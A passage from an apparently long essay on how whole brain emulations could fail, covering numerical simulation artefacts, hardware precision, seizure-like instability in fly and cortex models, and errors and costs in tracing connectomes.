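The cap stops the false spike, but the voltage is still wrong. After two steps the capped neuron is at −60 millivolts when it should be at −70, so a push of 15 millivolts would make it fire when it should take 25. A shorter step works better because it reduces $k$. A good solver may not be enough, since Huang and colleagues were already using one they considered highly precise.

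They don't report how often the artefact occurred, and their network was prone to seizure-like firing even with the cap. The mechanism is still worrying because it reverses the sign of a synapse, the kind of error that did the most damage in the fruit fly model described earlier, and it affects the neurons that receive the most inhibition. In an emulation, false spikes could activate more inhibitory cells, whose input would cause more false spikes. The fly model avoids the problem only because its synapses are less realistic. In that model, an inhibitory spike always lowers the neuron's voltage by the same amount, whatever the voltage was before.

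### Limited precision and lost messages

Scientific software usually stores a number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. Large simulations often use fewer bits per number to save memory and move data between chips faster.

SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester to simulate neurons in real time, stores synaptic strengths in 16 bits. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a typical excitatory strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes was stored as 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on the format, making it 1 or 2 percent too weak. In both formats the nearest available value was above 0.0878, so the machine appears to round down. Always rounding down in the finer format would weaken the model's average excitatory synapse by about 0.6 percent, but its inhibitory synapses, which are four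 times as strong, by only about 0.1 percent. Rounding can therefore bias the balance between excitation and inhibition, though this bias is small and would make the network quieter.

Storing numbers in fewer bits can distort a few extreme values more than the rest. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved the fruit fly model to Intel chips and stored each connection strength in 9 bits. They had to cap the strongest connections, which were up to nine times over the limit. The cap changed only 1,091 connections, or 0.007 percent of the total. In a test with simulated sugar, most neurons fired at about the right rate, but one group fired too fast. The team confirmed that the cap was the cause by applying it in ordinary software, which produced the same deviation.

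Large simulations also have to send spikes between processors. Standard programs let processors run independently for no longer than the shortest synaptic delay, then make them all exchange spikes before continuing. A slow connection therefore slows the simulation without changing the result. SpiNNaker doesn't wait, and drops a spike if the receiving processor stays busy for too long. Van Albada and colleagues avoided losing spikes by running their model 20 times slower than real time and staggering when processors sent them.

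An emulation that had to keep pace with a robot body or a conversation could not slow down like this. It would probably lose the most spikes when its neurons were most active, so the fault might appear only at those times. The number format could also fail during high activity. The SpiNNaker team chose its format assuming that the model's neurons would fire about 30 times a second at random moments. A seizure would violate both assumptions, and the summed input might then exceed the largest number the machine could store.

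### Divergence without illness

Two runs of the same emulation could soon differ in every spike even if nothing was wrong with either. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same inputs in a different order can give a slightly different total. Morrison and colleagues point out that in a chaotic network, this difference is enough to produce a completely different pattern of spikes within a short time.

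*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* compares two runs of a model of 3.5 million neurons. Both runs used the same random numbers, but in one, a single neuron in the visual cortex was made to fire an extra spike. Within 50 milliseconds, spike counts differed between the runs in every area of the model. Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 simulation of the whole cortex behaved similarly, and *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* lists the simulation's extreme sensitivity to initial conditions as a shortcoming.

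But living cortex is also sensitive to small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that processes whisker touch and found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to. From this they calculated that a cortical neuron's voltage fluctuates by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because precise spike times would be too unreliable. If so, an emulation can get the timing of individual spikes wrong without losing much information.

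*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that adding spikes to a single neuron in awake mice excited a wide area around it, and that the researchers could tell from the response which neuron they had stimulated. A few extra spikes may therefore carry some information rather than being pure noise. But the brain presumably has to cope with stray spikes of its own all the time, so an occasional one from a rounding error is unlikely to make an emulation ill.

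### Comparing statistics instead of spikes

Since healthy runs diverge, researchers compare distributions, such as how many neurons fire at each rate. One statistic is not enough, because very different activity can produce the same firing rates. If 1,000 neurons each fire five times a second, independently of one another, about five spikes occur in each millisecond. If they fire in unison, there are five bursts of 1,000 spikes each second with silence in between, which would look like a seizure. Correlations between neurons would reveal the difference, as would a spectrum, which shows how strong the activity is at each frequency. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* recommends combining firing rates, correlations and repeated spike patterns for this reason.

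Van Albada and colleagues used such a comparison to test SpiNNaker against NEST, a standard simulation program that uses 64-bit numbers. Both ran a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, for ten seconds of brain time. They compared firing rates, the irregularity of the gaps between spikes, and correlations between pairs of neurons. They then ran NEST again with different random wiring, starting voltages and input. Changing the simulator made about as much difference as changing these random choices, so the arithmetic had little effect.

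Newer hardware has given similar results. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran the same model 22.7 times faster than real time on chips designed for machine learning. They used 32-bit numbers for their main results, but the model also passed its statistical tests with 16-bit synaptic strengths. *Spark* (2026) uses 16-bit numbers for the neuron equations themselves, with good fidelity. That test covered single neurons for one second, which is too short to reveal slow drift.

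All this is good evidence that ordinary rounding doesn't cause seizures in a small patch of cortex with fixed synapses, but it is much weaker evidence about a whole mind. Statistics for a large population can hide a fault in a few neurons, like the group that fired too fast on the Intel chips. They also don't measure whether an emulation has kept its memories or its language.

Unlike other sources of error, a team can test for arithmetic errors without new biological data. They can rerun the emulation with shorter steps, interpolated spikes and 64-bit numbers, and see whether the symptom goes away. Because runs diverge, they would have to do this many times. If an emulation has a seizure in one run out of five, a single rerun has an 80 percent chance of being seizure-free even if the change did nothing. It would take 14 reruns for the chance that all of them are seizure-free to fall below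 5 percent.

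## Could miscalibrated neurons and synapses cause seizures?

In a simulated brain, wrong synapse strengths can cause seizure-like activity, meaning excessive and often synchronous firing that the network does not quickly suppress. This happened in an early model of the fly brain, and its builders could not stop it by strengthening inhibition.

### Loop gain

Suppose the neurons in a group excite one another and also receive a steady input $x$ from outside. If each unit of activity in the group feeds $g$ units back into it, the activity $r$ settles where

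$$r = x + g\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{x}{1-g}.$$

The number $g$ is the loop gain. A gain of 0.90 multiplies the input by 10, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. At a gain of 1, activity never reaches a steady state and keeps climbing, as errors did in the earlier feedback equation.

The damage from an error therefore depends on how close the loop's gain already is to 1. If every synapse in a loop with a gain of 0.5 is 1 percent too strong, the output rises by about 1 percent. At a gain of 0.95, the same error raises the output by 23 percent, and an error of 5.3 percent brings the gain to 1. Loops with a gain near 1 also settle slowly. A group of cells that would settle in 20 milliseconds without feedback takes about 400 milliseconds at a gain of 0.95.

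Real circuits contain inhibitory cells too. Call the activity of the excitatory group $E$ and that of the inhibitory group $I$, and let

$$E = x + aE - bI, \qquad I = cE - dI.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly excitatory cells drive one another, $b$ how strongly inhibitory cells suppress them, $c$ how strongly excitatory cells drive inhibitory ones, and $d$ how strongly inhibitory cells suppress one another. Solving for $E$ gives the same formula as before, with an effective gain of

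$$g = a - \frac{bc}{1+d}.$$

With $a=2$, $b=1.5$, $c=2$ and $d=1$, the activity of the excitatory cells would keep growing without inhibition, but inhibition brings the effective gain down to 0.5. Experiments in mice suggest that parts of the cortex work like this. If the modellers make the inhibitory synapses onto excitatory cells 20 percent too weak, the gain rises to 0.8 and the network amplifies its input fivefold instead of twofold. If these synapses are a third too weak, the gain reaches 1.

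The network's stability also depends on timing. With the original strengths, it is stable if both groups respond equally fast. If the inhibitory group takes more than twice as long to respond as the excitatory group, inhibition arrives too late and the activity rises and falls in growing swings. A modeller could therefore get every strength right and still produce rhythmic bursts by making inhibition too slow.

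The same idea applies to a whole brain's connection matrix, the table of connection strengths between all pairs of neurons. Some patterns of activity keep their shape when they pass through the matrix and are only multiplied by a number, called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue's real part acts like the loop gain in these equations, so the pattern fades if the real part is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. An imaginary part makes the pattern oscillate. In the two-group example, the eigenvalues are about $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, so the activity oscillates as it fades.

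A single eigenvalue with a real part above 1 can destabilise the network. Even if thousands of circuits were safely calibrated, one small cluster with a gain of 1.05 could start a seizure. An average over the whole brain would not reveal that cluster.

An obvious check is whether excitation and inhibition cancel in each neuron's inputs. In simple, densely connected random networks, this condition keeps the eigenvalues close together. Ansari and Shukla (2026), in *On the synaptic matrix eigenvalues of sparsely connected neural networks*, tested it on random networks in which cells connect only to their neighbours, as most cortical cells do. It made little difference, and large stray eigenvalues remained. The result shows only that a network can pass this check and still be unstable, because the matrices are not maps of any brain.

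### The fly model that kept seizing

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whole-brain stability. As described earlier, inhibition could make neurons in their simulation fire by mistake, but they had removed that artefact before these tests. Their network had 20,089 neurons and 1,044,020 synapses, counting all the contacts from one neuron to another as one synapse. They wanted it to rest quietly with no sensory input. Each neuron received weak random noise, which alone would make it fire only about once every four minutes.

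The team scaled all the excitatory synapses by one constant and all the inhibitory synapses by another. When the two constants were equal, the average firing rate climbed to nearly 100 spikes per second within one second. They then varied the ratio of inhibition to excitation from 0.1 to 100. Stronger inhibition greatly lowered the average firing rate and delayed the seizure-like activity, but no ratio prevented the activity, and it never stopped once it had started.

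Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some excitatory neurons received very little inhibition, so strengthening it hardly affected them. The inhibitory neurons also inhibited one another heavily. The formula for two groups shows why this second point matters. Multiplying the strength of every inhibitory synapse by $s$ changes the stabilising term to

$$\frac{s\,bc}{1+s\,d},$$

which can never exceed $bc/d$, however large $s$ becomes. With the values used above, the limit is 3. If the excitatory cells' own gain $a$ were 4 or more, no amount of extra inhibition would be enough, because the inhibitory cells would mostly be silencing each other.

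Short-term depression did help. It is a temporary weakening that many real synapses show after they have been active. Each spike uses up some of the transmitter that is ready for release, and the supply takes time to recover. If each spike uses up half of what is left and the recovery time constant is 125 milliseconds, the synapse recovers almost completely between spikes at one spike per second, but works at about 14 percent of its full strength at 100 spikes per second. The loop gain therefore drops when the network is most active.

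Huang and colleagues set the inhibition ratio to 10 and gave every synapse this property. When the recovery time was longer than 125 milliseconds, seizure-like activity took up at most half of each ten-second run, and each episode generally lasted no more than a few seconds. That is a large improvement, though a person who spent even a quarter of their time in seizures would be gravely ill. At 600 milliseconds, the model's activity was a more varied mix of quiet periods and bursts.

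The team also built a shuffled network, in which each connection kept its strength and sending neuron but went to a random target. Short-term depression did not stabilise this network even with a recovery time of one second. So the fly's wiring contributed to stability, but only in combination with short-term depression.

For several reasons, the model is a poor guide to how often emulations would have seizures. Its neurons came from many different flies and amounted to 13 to 20 percent of one brain. The team had no images of the synapses and inferred connections from how close two neurons' branches lay after software fitted them into a standard brain. On 442 neurons with known wiring, this method found 71 percent of the real connections and falsely linked 5.8 percent of unconnected pairs. The team also used software to estimate which branches send signals and which receive them. Most of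 the electrical parameters were typical values from the literature.

The transmitters may matter even more. Huang and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, and about 64 percent of their excitatory neurons used it. They acknowledge that glutamate often inhibits neurons in the fly, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always does. Some of the instability may therefore come from treating thousands of inhibitory neurons as excitatory. On the other hand, 40 percent of the neurons in the sample used GABA, the fly's main inhibitory transmitter, compared with a predicted 14 percent in the complete brain. Huang and colleagues also defined seizures broadly, counting any rapid surge to an average of more than one spike per second. The result is still relevant because an emulation could contain the same kinds of mistake, but it does not show that an accurate copy of a fly's brain would be unstable.

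### Why later fly models stay quiet

Later modellers mostly avoided the problem by starting with no neurons firing. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, even strong sugar input activates less than 0.4 percent of the brain's neurons. When Wang and colleagues ran that model on Intel chips, the active neurons averaged about 30 spikes per second, but the average over the whole brain was only about 0.1. They also tested the chips with every neuron firing at up to 40 spikes per second, but they generated those spikes at random and made the synapses too weak to have any real effect, partly to prevent runaway excitation. The test therefore measured the hardware's speed and couldn't show whether the brain model would have been stable.

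Shiu and colleagues also changed the global synaptic weight by 30 percent, but this test is not very informative about seizures either, because they adjusted the sensory input to offset the change and checked only whether particular neurons still responded. The test did show that activity can fail to spread, since water-sensing neurons largely lost their ability to drive the feeding muscle's motor neuron when the weight was 30 percent lower.

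In a later study, *From perception to valence* (2025), Christie, Dadyala and colleagues set out to trace sweet taste to the dopamine neurons that signal reward. Activity had to travel further, so they raised the weight from 0.275 millivolts per synapse to between 0.37 and 0.39, an increase of 35 to 42 percent. More of the reward neurons responded as the weight and the stimulation rate went up. Silencing a pair of neurons called fox almost eliminated the response, and imaging of dissected fly brains confirmed that stimulating fox neurons activates reward neurons.

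Asis (2026) repeated the simulation in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, but at most 17 of the 307 reward neurons responded, compared with roughly 200 in Christie and colleagues' version. Silencing the fox neurons made no difference, so Asis suspected that the few responses came from bursts of activity across the whole brain. The two versions may have differed in a setting that the original paper does not specify, such as whether to leave out very weak connections. If Asis is right about the bursts, a weight about 40 percent too high is enough to make this quiet model unstable, at least in one implementation.

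Runaway activity has also appeared in part of a model whose synaptic weights had not been changed. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord, using the same parameters as Shiu and colleagues. In the model, 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells in the fly's learning centre, responded to an odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. Nearly the same cells responded to different odours.

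The activity came from a loop between two kinds of neuron at an earlier stage of the smell pathway. When the model started from silence and received no input, the Kenyon cells stayed silent. A weak input of five spikes per second started the loop, and 67 percent of the Kenyon cells kept firing after the input stopped. The main cause was 105 excitatory cells that, in a real fly, influence other cells largely through direct electrical junctions. The model had no such junctions and treated every chemical synapse of these cells as excitatory and full-strength. Reducing their output to 15 percent lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6.1 percent.

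Two other projects had the same fault. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which used the same connectome, reports that without two edits to the smell circuit, an odour started self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. Asis found the fault in a different fly's connectome, where any two of eight odours activated almost exactly the same cells. Since all these models treat the connections of the same excitatory cells as ordinary chemical synapses, building several emulations independently would not necessarily expose a shared error.

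The fault was hard to see in the network's behaviour until it learned. Minnick and colleagues put their uncorrected network in a virtual body, and it found 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of arenas. They also applied a punishment signal, which weakens certain synapses of active Kenyon cells, when no odour was present. All 20 virtual flies with the corrected network still walked to the odour afterwards, but none of the 20 with the uncorrected network did. Their Kenyon cells had been firing all along, so they learned to avoid a smell that was absent when they were punished. A hand-written rule converts the network's output into turns, so the experiment doesn't fully capture how a fly would behave, but it shows that self-sustaining activity can distort learning without producing anything that looks like a seizure.

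### When the surrounding chemistry changes

Calibrating each synapse once may not be enough, because its strength depends on the fluid around the cells. Calcium in that fluid makes synapses more likely to release transmitter when a spike arrives. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. When the researchers varied the calcium level, they found a sharp transition near 1.3 millimolar. The simulated tissue fired in synchronous bursts above that level, while below it the neurons fired irregularly and largely independently, as they do in an awake animal.

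Calcium has this effect because many connections between excitatory cells depend on it more steeply than some of the connections involving inhibitory cells, so a higher level tips the balance towards excitation. The synchronous state is not necessarily an error, since slices of living cortex behave similarly at about 2 millimolar, a level common in laboratory experiments but higher than in a living brain. But modellers take many of their synapse measurements from such slices. If they forgot to adjust the values for the brain's lower calcium level, every synapse could match its measurement and the network would still be in the wrong state.

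The project later built a much larger model of the same cortical area and recalibrated it, with calcium close to 1.05 millimolar. The model still lacked most of the input the area would receive from the rest of the brain, so the team substituted artificial noise, tuned separately for different classes of cell until their firing rates had realistic proportions. This produced activity much like that of living cortex, but the noise may also have compensated for faults elsewhere in the model. A whole brain emulation would have to generate the input from other regions itself.

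Chloride buildup can make a network unstable while it is running. The main inhibitory receptors let chloride into the neuron, which holds the voltage down only while there is much less chloride inside the cell than outside. Heavy firing makes chloride build up faster than the cell can pump it out, which weakens inhibition.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Role of chloride concentration in modulating seizure transitions*, simulated this in a sheet of 10,000 excitatory neurons with local and long-range inhibition. In their model the reversal potential, the voltage towards which inhibition pulls a cell, is

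$$E_{\text{Cl}} = -26.7 \,\ln\frac{110}{\text{Cl}_{\text{in}}}\ \text{mV},$$

where 110 is the chloride concentration outside the cell and $\text{Cl}_{\text{in}}$ the concentration inside, both in millimolar. At the normal inside level of 6, inhibition pulls the voltage towards −78 millivolts. At 12, it pulls towards −59, which is roughly the cell's resting voltage. At 20, it pulls towards −46, just short of the normal firing threshold of −45, and can no longer do much to stop the cell from firing.

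The team varied the share of the inhibitory current carried by chloride rather than bicarbonate, then briefly perturbed the network. When the chloride share was high, the network went through the stages of a typical convulsive seizure: a build-up, a tonic stage of sustained firing and a clonic stage of repeated bursts. At intermediate values it skipped the tonic stage, and at low values no seizure started. Stronger inhibition shortened the bursting when the chloride share was slightly reduced, but made almost no difference when the share was high.

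This is a second way for extra inhibition to fail, besides the one in the fly model. It also means that an emulation could pass a test at rest and then have a seizure after several seconds of intense activity. The model is simplified, with no separate equations for the inhibitory neurons' voltages, and its stages are patterns in a sheet of idealised cells. But some evidence from patients supports it. In brain tissue surgically removed from people with temporal lobe epilepsy, researchers have found neurons that became more active in response to GABA, probably because they contained too much chloride.

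An inhibitory system can fail while its neurons keep firing. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a spiking simulation at the scale of a human brain and compares it with an "epilepsy network". In the epileptic version, the inhibitory cells kept firing at fairly steady rates, but their activity no longer rose and fell with that of the excitatory cells. Checking only the average rate of inhibitory firing would probably miss this. The wiring came from brain scans too coarse to show individual neurons, so we can infer little about any particular patient from the comparison.

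### What human epilepsy adds

Inherited forms of epilepsy are the best evidence that small parameter errors can cause seizures in a human brain. Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy, usually results from a fault in one of a child's two copies of the gene SCN1A, which codes for a sodium channel that helps neurons fire. Inhibitory neurons rely on this channel more than excitatory neurons do. In mice with the same fault, it is mainly the inhibitory cells that fire too little, which leaves excitatory cells less restrained. Losing half of these channels would correspond, in an emulation, to halving one conductance, with the most serious effect in inhibitory neurons.

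Other mutations correspond to different parameters. Faults in the potassium channel gene KCNQ2 weaken a current that restrains repeated firing. Faults in GABRG2 affect a receptor for GABA, and faults in STXBP1 disrupt neurotransmitter release. Modellers would have to infer all of these properties, and if they got one wrong for every cell of a type, the error would resemble a mutation more than random damage.

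Genetic epilepsies could understate or overstate the risk of seizures in an emulation. A child with a mutation has had it since conception, so the brain has adapted to it as it developed, sometimes in harmful ways. An emulation would get all its errors at once and might have no slow repair processes to reduce their effects. But most people with epilepsy have no known single-gene cause, and many carriers of milder mutations never have a seizure. Human brains tolerate considerable variation in neuronal and synaptic parameters.

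Doctors classify seizures mainly by where they begin. Focal seizures start in a network on one side of the brain and may stay there or spread. Generalised seizures involve networks on both sides from the beginning. In an emulation, a single miscalibrated circuit would be more likely to cause focal seizures, while an error in a global constant would be more likely to cause generalised ones. This is only a rough guide, because local activity can spread quickly and a global error may affect the most excitable region first.

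Most human seizures stop on their own within a couple of minutes. Several processes probably help, including depleted synapses, potassium currents that build up with activity, and chemicals such as adenosine that accumulate in the tissue. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts more than five minutes as status epilepticus, an emergency in which seizures continue or recur without recovery between them, and which can kill neurons. The fly model without short-term depression was in something like permanent status epilepticus because it had no mechanism for ending the activity.

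Simulated neurons would not die unless the software modelled cell death, but their synapses could change if learning was switched on. Five minutes of brain time may be hard for an operator to judge. They would pass in 13 seconds on the fastest hardware described earlier, which ran a patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time, but would take ten hours at the speed of the 2024 Fudan simulation, about 1/120 of real time.

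### Would a seizing emulation feel anything?

Anders Sandberg has reportedly suggested that an emulation is probably not conscious during a seizure. If so, seizures, which are among the most likely failures of an early emulation, would also be among the least morally worrying.

An emulation would plausibly be unconscious during some seizures. People lose consciousness in a generalised tonic-clonic seizure, in which the whole body stiffens and then jerks, and they usually remember nothing of it. In a typical absence seizure, a person stops and stares for several seconds and then carries on, often unaware of the gap. Many theories of consciousness would predict this, since they require different parts of the brain to do different things, which is impossible when neurons fire in unison. A network in which every cell fires close to 100 times a second is plausibly unconscious too.

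In focal seizures, by contrast, many people stay fully aware and can describe the experience afterwards. Depending on where in the brain the activity is, they may feel a rising sensation in the stomach, tingling in a hand, sudden fear or intense déjà vu. Some see flashing lights or smell something unpleasant that isn't there. A few report bliss. These are seizures in the ordinary medical sense, and some are very distressing.

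A person can be conscious during a seizure even if both sides of their body move dramatically. Seizures in the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps organise movement, can stiffen both arms while the person remains aware and unable to stop it. Focal status epilepticus with preserved awareness can last for hours or longer.

According to a leading explanation, focal seizures in the temporal lobe often cause unconsciousness indirectly, by suppressing deeper structures that keep the rest of the cortex awake. The cortex outside the seizure then shows slow waves like those of deep sleep. If an emulation's builders modelled the cortex well but replaced those deeper structures with a constant input, a temporal lobe seizure could leave the emulation conscious when it would have made the original person unconscious.

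A person who cannot recall a seizure may have been unconscious, or may have been conscious without forming a memory. Some patients answer questions during a seizure and later don't remember doing so. If an emulation reported nothing after a seizure, we likewise couldn't tell from that alone whether it had been conscious during it. It might also be conscious before and after the seizure, and people often wake from convulsions confused, frightened or in pain.

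Sandberg's suggestion is therefore reasonable for activity that has taken over the whole network, but not for seizures in general. Careful but imperfect modelling seems more likely to produce small local loops, like the one in the fly's smell circuit, and these are the most likely to leave consciousness intact.

### Too much inhibition

The opposite error makes a network too quiet. In the formula for two groups, strong inhibition can make the effective gain negative, so the network responds less to an input than it would without feedback. Signals then fade before they reach the cells that should act on them.

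The fly models show how easily a correction can overshoot. When Minnick and colleagues tried to fix the smell circuit by making all its local neurons inhibitory, only 1.4 percent of Kenyon cells responded to an odour. Asis reversed the sign of 44 excitatory cells in the corresponding circuit, and 0.7 percent responded, too few to tell one odour from another. To compensate, Asis multiplied the strength of the next set of synapses by eight. With a factor of six, the simulated fly still learned to avoid a punished odour, but the effect was about half as large, and the fly learned a second odour much less completely. A modest error of this kind might therefore impair learning without silencing the circuit.

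A model that starts silent can hide such errors, because a modeller cannot tell whether inhibition is too strong until neurons are firing. Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron in their model random background input averaging two events per second. The feeding motor neuron's response to sugar fell from 1.9 spikes per second in the silent model to 0.35, and no longer met their criterion for a working pathway.

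The nearest human comparison is general anaesthesia. Propofol and several other anaesthetics work largely by strengthening inhibition through GABA receptors, and at high doses the cortex alternates between bursts of activity and near silence. An emulation with far too much inhibition everywhere might be unconscious in a similar way. But if the excess affected only the pathways to its simulated muscles or voice, the emulation might seem switched off while the rest of its brain was active.

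Extra inhibition can cause some seizures. Certain cells in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, fire a burst as they recover from strong inhibition, and this can sustain a rhythm between the thalamus and the cortex. Drugs that raise GABA levels, such as tiagabine and vigabatrin, can make absence seizures worse for this reason. An engineer who increased inhibition across the brain to stop an emulation from repeatedly freezing for ten seconds might therefore make the attacks longer.

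## What would missing or false connections do?

A stroke that cuts the route between two healthy parts of the brain can leave a person able to write a sentence but unable to read it back. An emulation could similarly lose connections if software made mistakes when tracing them in the brain scan. Unlike a stroke, these mistakes could also add connections that the original brain never had.

### How a scan becomes a wrong map

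The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so a small misalignment between the images of neighbouring slices can put one axon where its neighbour should be. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, misalignments are a dominant cause of tracing errors, although the best methods have cut them to 0.06 percent of image pairs. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even at that rate it could cross about 30 misalignments.

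Slices also tear, fold or go missing. Losing three neighbouring slices of 35 nanometres leaves a gap twice as wide as the thinnest axons, and the software has to guess which fragments on either side belong to the same axon. This affects every axon that crosses the gap, so a run of lost slices can disconnect many axons along a single plane, as a knife cut would.

Even with good images, the tracing program has to determine which fragments belong to the same neuron. Requiring stronger evidence to join two fragments reduces merge errors but leaves more split errors. Developers usually prefer splits, even though they leave many broken axons in the map, because merges can chain together. If the program joins neuron A to B and B to C, all three become one cell. In the simplest random model, false joins produce only small clusters as long as neurons average fewer than one false partner each. At an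 average of 1.5, a single merged cell contains 58 percent of all the neurons.

Other programs look for synapses and identify transmitters. They can miss a synapse, mark one where none exists, or get its direction backwards. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise six transmitters in images of fly synapses, and it was right for 87 percent of single synapses and 94 percent of neurons. Some of its mistakes were systematic, such as labelling the odour-coding Kenyon cells, which release acetylcholine, as dopamine cells. Huang and colleagues instead inferred each neuron's transmitter from the genetic tool used to make the cell visible. In mammals, excitatory and inhibitory synapses usually look different under an electron microscope, so software should confuse them less often.

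### How many errors remain after checking

FlyWire, the fly connectome that Shiu and colleagues used, took about three million proofreading edits, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly 20 edits per neuron. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (Gillet, Sayre and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour at 33 person-years, spread over about five calendar years.

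The map still has gaps. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), who published it, could assign over 90 percent of the sending sides of its synapses to proofread neurons, but fewer than half of the receiving sides. Most of the unassigned receiving sides are on fine twigs that nobody has attached to a cell.

Mammalian maps are much less complete. MICrONS, a project that imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, had proofread the axons of about 1,700 neurons, around 2 percent of the total, by January 2025. *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* describes a check of 500 neurons of one type, deep in a bird's brain, in which six neurons, or 1.2 percent, had a false merge. The check required only 200 micrometres of axon and 200 of dendrite (the branches that receive input) per neuron, and a human axon can be hundreds of times longer. At the same rate per millimetre, an axon of 100 millimetres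 would have up to three false merges. That would be enough to create a giant cell in the random model, so proofreaders could not leave merges uncorrected.

AI models are getting good at some of these checks. Li and colleagues tested several on about 102,000 proofreading decisions, mostly from mouse and fly tissue. After training on similar examples, the best model scored 95 percent on split errors and 91 percent on merge errors, where guessing would score 50 percent. When they trained models on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human tissue, the best scores fell to about 85 percent on split errors and 77 percent on merge errors.

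Because most places in a map are correct, a checker that is right 77 percent of the time can raise far more false alarms than it finds merges. If 100 of 10,000 places contain a merge, it finds 77 of them and raises about 2,300 false alarms. Merges are also harder to repair than to find. *ContactCut* (2026) notes that researchers have reported human-level identification of false merges, but have not reported comparable performance in correcting them.

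### What proofreading costs

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. According to Schons, the report estimates that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. The proofreading works out at $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The report puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years.

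The range is rough. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, gives the same total as Schons but adapts the estimate as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would come to $14–30 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about $400 for the local axon of one difficult mouse neuron, but also cite a total of "upwards of $1 billion" for the whole brain.

Newer tools make these figures look dated. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports that automated checking cut manual proofreading time by a third on one dataset. Google's PATHFINDER saves much more time. Schons gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If each hour needs a human proofreader, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Schons now thinks recent advances could make a full mouse brain map possible in about five years for $100 million.

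Proofreading a human brain at PATHFINDER's speed would still take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years. That is far less than the 300 billion hours that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates from the effort proofreaders spent on a sample of human cortex, but it is impractical. PATHFINDER also reached that speed on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown it can do the same on other data.

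E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier with protein barcodes. Viruses carry genes into living neurons, and each neuron then makes its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match two fragments of a cell even across a gap. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its method provides over 750 times as many distinct labels as earlier multicolour methods. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But for a human emulation, doctors would have to give the viruses to the person before death. An advanced virus that can be injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Zanichelli and colleagues also calculate that with a 25-bit code, about 10 million human neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

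Proofreaders will stop before the map is perfect, whatever the method. *Autoproof* (2025) says that ensuring an entire segmentation is correct is intractable, and that teams generally aim for a certain level of completeness instead. Two maps with the same level of completeness can have very different faults.

### Why long pathways would disappear first

Suppose that tracing breaks an axon at random points, once every $\lambda$ millimetres on average. The chance that an axon of length $L$ has no break is

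$$P = e^{-L/\lambda}.$$

If the average distance between breaks is 10 millimetres, the chances are as follows:

| Axon length | What it might connect in a human brain | Chance of no break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | Neighbouring cells | 99% |
| 1 mm | Cells in the same small patch of cortex | 90% |
| 10 mm | Nearby areas | 37% |
| 50 mm | Different lobes | 0.7% |
| 100 mm | The front and back of the brain, or the two hemispheres | 0.005% |

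Most connections in the cortex are short, so a map like this could get most connections right and still contain almost no long pathways. To keep 90 percent of the 100-millimetre axons intact, the software would have to trace 950 millimetres between breaks, 95 times as far as in the example.

Cutting the brain into slabs adds to the problem. Laboratories usually divide tissue into slabs about a millimetre thick before slicing it finely, so a 100-millimetre axon may cross 100 boundaries between slabs. If the software has a 99 percent chance of matching the axon correctly at each boundary, it has only a 37 percent chance of matching it correctly at all 100.

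The formula uses the same error rate for every millimetre of axon. The long fibres in the brain's white matter often have a thick fatty coating that makes them easier to follow, so the true losses might be smaller. A pathway also contains many axons, so some could survive. The corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, has about 200 million, and 9,000 of them would survive even if they were all 100 millimetres long, though that is a tiny fraction. The little evidence available supports the general pattern. In the songbird map, every class of neuron that sends axons to other regions had fragmented ones. *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* warns that errors accumulate along an axon and a single error can attach a whole branch to the wrong neuron.

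Highly branched cells are vulnerable even if no single branch is very long. In rats, the axon of one dopamine neuron can have a total length of more than half a metre. One break every 10 millimetres would split it into over 50 pieces.

### Which syndromes might result?

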